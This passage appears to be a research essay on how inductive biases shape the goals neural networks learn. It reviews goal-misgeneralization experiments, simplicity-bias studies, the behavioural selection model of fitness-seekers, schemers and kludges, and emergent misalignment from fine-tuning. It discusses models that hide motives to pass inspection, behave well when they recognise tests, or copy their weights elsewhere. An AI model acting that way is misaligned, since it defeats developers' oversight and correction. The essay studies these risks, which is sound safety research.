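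One experiment seemed to support Hubinger's claim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the line blocked the way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents and explained the result differently. The agent sees a shrunken picture of the maze, and they noticed that the lines disappeared from it about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the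 line was green, many agents chose the line, which had the right shape but the wrong colour, while others still chose the gem.

The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid, but an agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line. On a black background, the agents divided roughly evenly between those that preferred a red line and those that preferred a green one. This preference explained 56 per cent of the variance in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. The random seed therefore determined which grid an agent relied on, and this arbitrary choice could look like a preference for colour or for shape. The choice of grid does not explain why one agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. That agent may have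 partly learned the shape.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one that remained highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, a study with ten seeds would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including such an agent.

The ranking of other cues also changes with the images. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mainly by texture, whereas those trained on Hermann and Lampinen's drawings favoured shape over texture. Fairly small networks trained from scratch on simple images usually favour colour over shape, but not always. Hubinger's example still shows that inductive bias can determine which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns, but it doesn't show that the bias leads to the same solution in every run, which his argument about low path dependence requires.

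### Simple cues against more reliable ones

When two cues are equally reliable, a slight bias is enough to determine which one a network relies on. To measure the strength of that bias, researchers can make the harder cue more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network inputs of 32 bits. The easy cue was a weighted sum of the first 16 bits. The harder cue used the other 16 and required an exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds. When the XOR cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the easy cue 80 per cent, the network still relied more on the easy cue.

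A prior based on program length would have favoured the XOR cue. Predicting with 90 per cent reliability instead of 80 saves an ideal Bayesian learner about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits over the 256 training examples. XOR should add fewer than 65 bits to a program, because it is a single operation in most programming languages. Depth and sensitivity both favour the easy cue, because one layer cannot compute XOR and changing either condition changes XOR's value.

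In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a cue simpler when a boundary that uses it to separate the two classes needs fewer straight pieces. For their simplest cue, one class lies on the left and the other on the right. For more complex cues, the classes alternate in five or seven bands. They trained networks on data with one simple cue and many complex ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, and then shuffled a cue's values among the test examples to see whether the predictions changed. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

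Larger networks did the same with pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. All four architectures used only the digit, although one could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so that it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy on its own, and kept the seven-band cues perfectly reliable. The networks still ignored the bands and scored about 95 per cent on the test data. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data, so they must have memorised many of the uninformative examples. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the same networks learned the bands perfectly.

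This result is hard to reconcile with a preference for short programs. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50,000 training examples. The simple cue would be uninformative in about 5,000 of them, and storing their labels would take about 5,000 bits. A rule for seven bands needs a direction in the 50-dimensional input space and six boundaries, or about 560 bits at 10 bits per number. Yet the network memorised the labels, which is the longer description. The likely reason is that gradient descent finds the simple cue first, and memorising one more exception then reduces the loss sooner than building a new rule.

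A cue's *availability* is how easily a network can extract it, as distinct from how reliably it predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately. They hid two numbers in 100-dimensional inputs. One predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time. The other was correct 85 per cent of the time, but they multiplied it by 64 to make it more available. Networks relied on the amplified number more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear networks showed little bias.

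The paper also analyses a wide network with two layers, using some approximations. The network is most sensitive to the cue with the largest value of

a × μ,

where a is the amplification and μ increases with reliability. A reliability of 90 per cent corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85 per cent to μ = 1.04, so by this formula the weaker cue needs an amplification of only 1.24 to overtake the stronger one. In pictures, size has a similar effect. An image network preferred the colour of a large circle to that of a smaller, more reliable square. In photographs of birds over land or water, networks identified the birds better after Hermann and colleagues removed parts of the background or its colour.

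Amplifying a cue is an unusually good way to tell the complexity measures apart. Multiplying a numerical cue by 64 barely changes the length of a program that reads it and adds no circuit depth, so program length and depth do not predict the bias towards the amplified cue. Weight norm and sensitivity do predict it, because a network can read the amplified cue with weights 64 times smaller, and noise of a fixed size disturbs that cue less.

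Availability is harder to isolate in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with the shortcut's correlation with the true label, so the measure partly reflects reliability. With two shortcuts in the bird photographs, the measure also failed to detect the one that the network learned later. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition.

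### Cues in language models

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model's use of a cue after fine-tuning can be predicted from how easily the cue can be extracted from the pretrained model. The task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The researchers made 20 pairs, each combining a true rule, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, with a spurious cue, such as whether the noun before the verb is singular. They used each cue's prequential code length to measure how hard it was to extract.

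They then varied the share of training examples in which the spurious cue appeared without the true one, and recorded the smallest share that made a model follow the true rule almost perfectly. The easier the true rule was to extract relative to the spurious cue, the smaller the share the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true rule was easier to extract, models adopted it even if the training data never separated it from the spurious cue.

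A simpler experiment in the same paper separates program length from ease of learning. An LSTM network read sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious cue was the presence of a 2. In one version, the true rule was that the sequence contains a 1, written "1 in x" in Python. In another, the true rule was that the first and last numbers are equal, written "x[0]==x[-1]". The second rule is only five characters longer, but the network's code length for it was about 398,000 bits, compared with 290 for the first. The network learned the first rule when only 0.1 per cent of its 200,000 training examples contradicted the spurious cue. It failed to learn the second even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue. An ideal Bayesian learner should need only a few dozen such examples to overcome the 40 bits that five extra characters add.

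Which rule is more sensitive depends on the sequences used to measure sensitivity. The researchers drew the numbers in the sequences from 50,000 possibilities. On uniformly random sequences, the rule about equal ends is about a fifth as sensitive as the rule about containing a 1, because only two positions affect it. On the training sequences, it is about twice as sensitive, because changing either end of a positive example changes the answer.

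Pretraining can change which cues a network prefers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well. The models could learn to prefer the grammatical rule, but only from abundant pretraining data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes from more recent results that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. A ranking of cues in untrained image networks is therefore weak evidence about the later stages of a language model's training.

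Those stages often use reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that reinforcement learning also shows the bias that Lovering and colleagues found.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on competing goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right end during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this example to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward.

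Agents were far more likely to go for the coin in the test when it had been placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and tried a different remedy. Agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost 20 per cent of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. An enormous number of policies would collect the coins in those training levels and do something else elsewhere, but the agents learned the general rule. This is further evidence that counting policies cannot predict anything unless the policies are weighted.

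More training of the same kind does not have this effect. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin always at the end. The agent did only 3.63 per cent better than the baseline when the coin was moved, and the paper suggests that the agent may only have become better at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why the share of changed levels matters. Suppose a share α of the training levels distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, and each level gives a score between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy scores at most α below the best possible average. If training may stop at any policy within ε of that best average, it may stop at the proxy policy when α is no larger than ε. In CoinRun, the improvement at α = 0.02 suggests that ordinary training can respond to a loss of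 2 per cent or less.

The paper proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, so if the agent ignores the intended goal, the adversary will keep finding levels where this lowers its score. In the ideal case, the final agent scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments with a mouse seeking cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze, existing regret-based methods produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it. The method requires levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and a correct reward on those levels.

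CoinRun is poor evidence for any particular complexity measure because "go right" is simpler than "find the coin and go to it" by several measures. It is a shorter program, needs less depth, and depends on less of the picture. It may also be simpler by parameter volume, since the mouse agents that Elliott and colleagues trained had a lower local learning coefficient while they were still heading for the corner.

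### Which measure predicted best

The table shows whether each measure would have predicted the winning cue. Most predictions are inferred from the design of the experiment, because the researchers rarely calculated the measures. For program length, "no" means that the difference in bits is too small to outweigh the other cue's reliability or the contrary evidence. There is no agreed way to weigh the other measures against reliability, so the table scores only whether they favour the winning cue.

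| Contest | Winner | Program length | Ease of reading | Depth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or shape in drawings | Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Shape or texture in drawings | Shape | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Weighted sum (80 per cent reliable) or XOR (90 per cent) | Weighted sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two regions (95 per cent) or seven bands (100 per cent) | Two regions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
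| Amplified number (85 per cent) or plain number (90 per cent) | Amplified number | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Presence of a 2 or equal ends | Presence of a 2 | No | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the inputs |
| End of the level or coin | End of the level | Yes | Not measured | Yes | Yes |

Ease of reading has the best record of predicting which cue a network will use, but it is also the measure closest to the result it predicts. Lovering and colleagues measured it by training the whole network to detect each cue separately, so they found that a network offered two cues tends to use the one it learns faster alone. This is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't explain why the network learns one cue faster, and they note that they have not shown that ease of reading causes the preference. The measure also comes close to what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity.

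Sensitivity comes second, and one can calculate it without training anything. Program length, measured in Python, does worst. The rule about equal ends might be long in a language better suited to an LSTM, but one would have to study the network to identify that language, and the length of a goal in English or Python would not help predict the result.

Experiments cannot distinguish between complexity measures if every measure favours the same cue, as when colour competes with shape or the end of the level competes with the coin. A better design would first train a network to compute parity until a decoder could easily read parity from it, then fine-tune the network on data where parity and majority give the same answers. A simplicity argument would predict that the network uses parity if simplicity means ease of decoding, but majority if it means low sensitivity.

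### From cues to goals

A cue is a property of the current input that a network can use to produce the right output. A goal is an outcome that a system can reach by different routes, including when the usual cues are missing. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing which route leads to the outcome and checking whether the system changes its behaviour to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues let an agent in CoinRun pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, so it was moving in a direction rather than towards a particular place. The agent's *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the component that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies, and it would be misleading to infer a single goal for the agent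 from either. The researchers state that their work does not show that the agents learned an internal process of optimisation.

In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They had learned to pursue keys as if they were an end in themselves, rather than a means to open chests. Scheming requires the opposite, since a schemer treats good behaviour in training as a means to some other goal.

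Results on cues apply most directly to the choice between an intended goal and a proxy. Both are concepts that could explain the reward, and a pretrained model may already represent them. If goals behave like cues, the model will tend to adopt whichever concept is more accessible, and a small share of examples that separate the two can change which one it adopts, provided that the intended concept is not much harder to extract. This ranks the proxy policy above the direct one, as the toy example does, but here the proxy's advantage comes from its accessibility, which need not match the advantage of its 15-bit shorter description.

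The comparison with scheming is much weaker. A direct policy and a scheming policy both have to recognise what the developers want, so they can read the same cues from the same inputs but differ in how they use that information. Swapping the colours in a test shows which cue a network uses because the network answers the same way whether or not it is being tested. A schemer that recognised the test would give the answer its developers wanted.

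A model that plans can also derive information that it cannot read directly. Most of the networks in these experiments produced each answer in a single pass, which put cues that took several steps of reasoning at a disadvantage. A language model that writes out its reasoning might work out such cues easily. Researchers could test this by training a model on tasks where an obvious cue and a conclusion from several steps of reasoning always indicate the same action, then giving it tasks where they indicate different actions. Running the test with and without written reasoning would show whether the model still prefers easily read cues when it can reason before answering.

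## One general goal or several narrow ones

The experiments with cues gave a network two ways to do a single task. A model trained on thousands of different tasks can also behave well either through one goal that it applies everywhere or through many separate habits, each tied to a context.

Suppose each habit takes 5 bits to store. A model that handles only one kind of task then needs 5 bits, fewer than the scheming policy's 20 or the direct policy's 40. With ten kinds of task, the habits take 50 bits, more than either policy. The habits are still faster, because the model can act on them without working out what its goal requires.

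### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris treat both general goals and habits as "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. One pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some, and another might favour any action the model expects to bring reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that produce well-rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to keep it.

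One method for predicting whether a motivation will survive training uses a graph of causes and effects. For a model that writes code, the graph starts with the model's actions, which determine how many tests the code passes and how highly a second model rates it. These scores determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence each motivation keeps when developers deploy the model. That influence then has long-run effects on the world. To make a prediction, one finds the motivation's aim on the graph and asks whether a model that was good at achieving that aim would also increase the motivation's influence.

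Three kinds of motivation do about as well as any motivation can. Fitness-seekers aim for this influence or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers aim for one of its long-run effects, such as a world full of paperclips. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing the tests (including the faulty ones) and getting high scores from the model that rates the code. If these motivations are weighted correctly, the mixture produces the same well-rewarded actions as a single goal.

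These motivations are not exactly equal in fitness. A schemer might see a better route to paperclips than staying selected, such as copying its weights to another computer or making a deal with its developers, and either could reduce its influence. It might also mistake a test for a real opportunity. A kludge does badly in a new environment for which it has no suitable habit. Training also doesn't always find the fittest behaviour. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting some flaws in the reward because they never happened to try them, so a less fit motivation can survive.

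The components of the implicit prior, Mallen and Shlegeris's term for everything besides fitness, favour different candidates.

| Kind of model | Simplicity | Counting | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Favoured, because one goal covers every context | Few such goals | Faster than a schemer, slower than a kludge |
| Schemer | Favoured for the same reason | Very many such goals | Slowest |
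| Kludge | Disfavoured, because each context needs its own motivation | Very many mixtures | Fastest |

The count of kludges is an addition to the original comparison. If each of ten contexts had ten workable habits, there would be 10¹⁰ possible mixtures, or about 2³³. Specifying one mixture takes about 33 bits, so under a prior that halves a policy's weight with every bit, the number of mixtures only offsets the length of specifying one. The speed column is also less certain than it looks, because readers dispute whether speed belongs in the prior at all, and a schemer could rely on fast habits most of the time and override them only when it saw an opportunity.

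How varied the training is may matter more than any of these. When a model has no habit for an environment but knows which actions would score well, training strengthens whatever general motivation led it to those actions. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with language models, which learn general patterns of text because a general pattern helps with more passages than a memorised one. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, and then one motivation for each would be enough.

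### Why a schemer might turn into a fitness-seeker

Mallen's 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, also argues that training may turn a schemer into a model that simply wants reward. A schemer needs something like the rule "seek reward only while this serves the long-term goal". Training rewards the model for seeking reward, and the model never uses the exception, so the circuitry for the exception may degrade. Weight decay would shrink that circuitry, except for weights that the model also uses for its tasks.

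The essay also shows that "fitness-seeker" covers several goals. One is reward on the current episode. Another is the *return* on a single action, which is the sum of later rewards, each counting for less the further off it is:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and a model whose goal covers only its current action behaves like one whose goal covers the whole episode. The two models behave differently when developers reward individual steps. A third goal is influence in deployment, whether or not it comes through reward.

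The differences matter because developers also select among models. If they notice a reward-seeker and train against the signs of reward-seeking, they may end up with a model that wants influence and hides its motives, or with a schemer. Both want to be deployed, so both have a reason to pass inspection. The argument from unused machinery applies to an influence-seeker as well, since ordinary training never requires it to give up reward in order to stay deployed. Inspections do exercise its willingness to make that trade, but they exercise a schemer's reasoning too. Reinforcement learning alone may therefore produce a fitness-seeker more naturally than a schemer, but repeated inspection narrows that advantage.

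### How varied training can favour a general strategy

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a toy model to ask when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. In each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. If it reasons about reward with probability p, then

expected reward = p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L,

where s_R is its average reward when it reasons about reward and s_L is its average reward when it doesn't.

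A stripped-down version shows how the two compete. Let training adjust the log-odds of p and of s_L by gradient ascent, and hold s_R fixed. Then

rate of change of the log-odds of p = p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L),

rate of change of the log-odds of s_L = (1 − p) s_L(1 − s_L).

Suppose p starts at 0.001, s_R is 0.7 and s_L starts at 0.5. The first rate is about 0.0002 and the second is about 0.25. The local skill reaches 0.7 long before reward-seeking becomes common, and after that nothing favours reward-seeking.

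Now suppose there are N environments, that reward-seeking learned in one carries over fully to the others, and that local skills don't carry over at all. The first rate is then N times as large, and the second is unchanged. With 1,000 environments, the local skills still dominate, and p never reaches 0.2 per cent. With 10,000, reward-seeking becomes dominant before the local skills catch up. The number of environments needed is roughly inversely proportional to the starting value of p. A starting probability of one in a thousand is a disadvantage of about 10 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number needed.

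The essay's fuller model lets environments differ in difficulty and similarity, and a similar pattern holds. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be before it wins, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. This gives a reason to expect general goals that doesn't depend on their having a short description, since a general strategy wins because every environment trains it.

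The essay acknowledges that its result rests on strong assumptions. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that reasoning about reward helps at first. It proposes measuring these quantities in small language models before anyone relies on the predictions. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments. The habit of working out what the developers want would carry over too, and could benefit from diversity just as much where the reward is accurate. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also finds that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries at the start, which makes the starting probabilities as important as the number of environments.

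### Bad medical advice

Research on *emergent misalignment* comes closest to directly measuring general against narrow solutions. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user could start praising Nazis and giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The model's bad behavior was much broader than the training data required. Experts surveyed before the result came out failed to predict it.

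Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why models don't learn only the narrow habit they are trained on. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions with subtly wrong answers. In early results from the project, published in 2025, the model trained on 6,000 examples gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

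Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, and below that share the model learned neither the general nor the narrow solution well. Misaligned answers to the general questions disappeared only once the share fell to about a twelfth, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

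The researchers got the narrow solution by penalising the model for changing its predictions on questions outside medicine. The penalty was the *KL divergence* (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on those questions. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also seemed harmless on the general questions, but they had learned the general solution and then suppressed it. They became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made.

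### Comparing the two solutions

The researchers compared the two solutions using changes of three sizes. The smallest was a *steering vector*, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's activations in one layer. The other two were *low-rank adapters*, which add the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Changes of each size could implement either solution, so the two solutions would be equally simple if measured by parameter count.

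To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice at each norm. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm. When they scaled each solution to its best norm, the general one still had the lower loss.

To measure stability, they mixed noise into each solution x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random and at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every level of noise, the narrow solution's loss rose by more.

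The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them without the penalty. The models became broadly misaligned. In a further test on ordinary text of the kind found in pre-training, the general solution changed the model's predictions more, for a given norm, than the narrow one did.

| Test | Winner | Nearest complexity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a given norm | General | Weight norm, counted from the original model |
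| Loss after adding noise | General | Parameter volume close to the solution |
| Training without the penalty | General | None; it tests where gradient descent goes |
| Effect on ordinary text | General | None of the usual ones; it tests how prominent a concept already is |

The noise test corresponds to volume because a solution that tolerates random changes has more good settings of the weights around it. The test covers only the neighbourhood of a few solutions and the weights in the adapter or vector. The test without the penalty is relevant to path dependence. Its models started from the narrow solution and still ended at the general one, so the starting point did not decide the result in this case. No test measured program length, though "give bad advice" is presumably a shorter instruction than "give bad advice if the question is medical".

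In a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues said that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they had not checked whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalise. They also described emergent misalignment as obvious and not deceptive. A model that openly expresses contempt for humanity when asked about dinner guests is not scheming, so the experiment is evidence about general versus narrow behaviour but provides little evidence about hidden motives.

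### Fit or simplicity?

The general solution's lower loss complicates the interpretation. A simplicity argument is about models that fit the data equally well, and these two don't.

One of the researchers suggested an explanation in discussion. A model that misbehaves only on medical questions needs some internal test for whether a question is medical. If the test misses a medical question, the model gives a good answer where the training data contain a bad one, and the loss on that example is very large. A model that misbehaves everywhere doesn't need this test, so it avoids that error.

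Suppose both models normally give the bad answer a probability of 1/2, but the narrow model's test fails on 2 per cent of medical questions, where the probability falls to 1 in 1,024. Each failure adds 9 bits of loss, which averages 0.18 bits per example and totals 1,080 bits over 6,000 examples. The switch in the toy trigger policy takes only 30 bits to describe, so for an ideal Bayesian learner the difference in fit would matter far more than the difference in length. A failure rate of one in a thousand would add 54 bits, which is still more than the switch takes.

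A reader doubted that the test would fail so often, since language models easily recognise medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical without starting to admire dictators. The reader suggested that training may instead reach a good version of a simple policy sooner than a good version of a complicated one. If so, simplicity would cause the better fit, and the two explanations would be hard to tell apart in a short training run.

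Some of the gap may also come from the penalty. Training found the narrow solution while also trying to keep the model's behaviour unchanged elsewhere, and an extra constraint can never lower the best achievable loss on the medical data. One could check whether a faulty test is responsible by looking at how the gap is spread across the examples. If it were, a small share of medical questions would account for most of the gap, and the narrow model would do as well as the general one on the rest.

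In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), models with a lower loss on the narrow training data were more misaligned on other questions. The researchers then trained one model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that behaved clearly better at an equal or lower loss, and found none. On the larger sets of test questions, the biggest improvement without a higher loss was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. A longer or stronger run could lower the loss and spread misalignment without one causing the other, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but there is no sign in it of a narrow solution that ordinary training could easily reach.

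### How general is the general solution?

Several studies from 2026 find that fine-tuned models are not misaligned everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question was from the training questions in the original model's internal representation. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it comes from groups of up to 20 questions and from the layer that worked best, but models that had not been fine-tuned showed almost no such pattern.

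The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied subject and task separately and found that misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising a medical text.

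Soligo and colleagues had also reported that models trained on different bad datasets learn nearly the same direction in activation space, and that removing it restores aligned behaviour. Li and colleagues found this only for datasets of similar form. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but the similarity between those learned from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. After training on medical advice, that model gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the medical-advice direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. There may be several fairly general solutions, with the data determining which one training finds.

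Narrower solutions also appear without a special penalty. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When told in a system prompt to put its answer in a Python string, as in the coding data, it gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. With the same prompt but only 20 per cent insecure code in the training data, the rate was 22.3 per cent.

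In another experiment, they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent poisonous recipes answered "I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly every time, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

These models had learned a broad kind of misbehaviour with a condition attached, rather than the narrow habit in their data, since in the triggering context they did things that no training example contained. The helpful conversations penalised unconditional misbehaviour, and adding a condition avoided that penalty. The condition was also crude. A Python string or a mention of the sea is easier for a model to detect than a request's resemblance to the harmful examples, which fits the finding that networks use whichever cue is easiest to detect. The result resembles the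 trigger policy, though nobody had to design the trigger.

Claims about stability need similar care. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to undo the resulting misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. The apparent cure had depended largely on answer length, and a test of whether a model returns to an earlier solution could give a misleading result because of a similarly superficial feature of the data.

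### Simplicity relative to a pretrained model

In a neutral programming language, the general solution would be very long, because a program that misbehaves on every subject must specify what counts as harmful in medicine, finance, politics and so on. The narrow solution needs only the part about medicine and a test for medical questions, yet fine-tuning tends to produce the general one.

The explanation is probably that the model already has the long part. The quantity that matters is then K(g | w), the length of the goal given what the model knows, and a concept the model already represents needs only a pointer. Fine-tuning with an adapter makes the same change of reference point in the weights. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, a penalty on the size of the adapter limits

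‖θ − θ₀‖ and not ‖θ‖.

The theorems linking small weights to short programs concern the norm of the weights, ‖θ‖, so they don't show which behaviour is closest to the pretrained weights, θ₀. A behaviour that took a long pre-training run to build can require a smaller change from θ₀ than a much shorter program that the pretrained model doesn't already use.

Soligo and colleagues made a model with 14 billion parameters misbehave on many subjects by adding a steering vector of only 5,120 numbers to its activations. Their comparison on ordinary text suggests that pre-training had made the general concept prominent, but they ran no experiments on pre-training itself.

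Askin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on invented tasks, each with two acceptable kinds of answer, and called one kind "misaligned". They varied how much of the pre-training data used misaligned answers, then fine-tuned the networks to give them for one task in one domain. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pre-training from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled their spread to other domains, from about 7 to 15 per cent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. Misalignment also spread further on tasks that the networks had learned well, though this comparison covers only six tasks. Perhaps a network that has learned a task well uses the same computation in every domain, so a change in one domain changes them all.

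Changing the pre-training of real language models has had less effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pre-training data, including one that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI and one trained on filtered data. Before fine-tuning, some were much less misaligned than others. After fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, all of them showed emergent misalignment, and no kind of pre-training was consistently better. This is evidence against the idea that the misaligned behaviour comes from stories about AI, but weaker evidence against the idea that pre-training makes the behaviour easier to learn, because a model can learn what cruelty and bad advice look like from text that never mentions AI.

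The simple concept learned in fine-tuning seems to have a more local effect than a change of character, such as the model playing a villain from fiction. In fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When Li and colleagues instead told models to act evil, harmfulness on the same questions had almost no consistent relation to that distance, with an average correlation of −0.08.

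Part of the effect may also be forgetting. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum made models somewhat more misaligned, though the most downvoted ones did more harm. If safety training changes the pretrained model only shallowly, almost any fine-tuning could undo it, and the "general solution" would partly be the loss of something learned late. The models' internal activations on a question before fine-tuning also explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless their answers were afterwards.

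The four toy lengths measure what each policy adds to a shared world model, so they depend on which concepts that model already contains and could change in either direction. If pre-training on human text reduced the pointer to the intended goal from 40 bits to 15, the direct policy would be 5 bits shorter than the scheming policy, and the odds would be 32 to 1 in its favour. But human text also describes students who study only for the exam and machines that wait for a chance to act, so reward-seeking and scheming may also take few bits to add. Mallen and Shlegeris think the intended motivations could have a high prior because documents describing the model's proper behaviour make them salient. They also expect imitation of human text to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning.

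The comparison between narrow and general solutions suggests a test of which goals are simpler. Researchers could fine-tune some copies of a pretrained model towards an intended goal and others towards a long-term goal that calls for the same behaviour in training, then compare the norm of the change and its tolerance of noise. All the copies would give the same answers on the training data, so a difference in fit could not explain the result, as it can in the comparison on bad medical advice. The second kind of copy would be hard to produce, because researchers would have to train it on cases where the two goals call for different behaviour. The measurements would then partly reflect what the copy learned from those cases.
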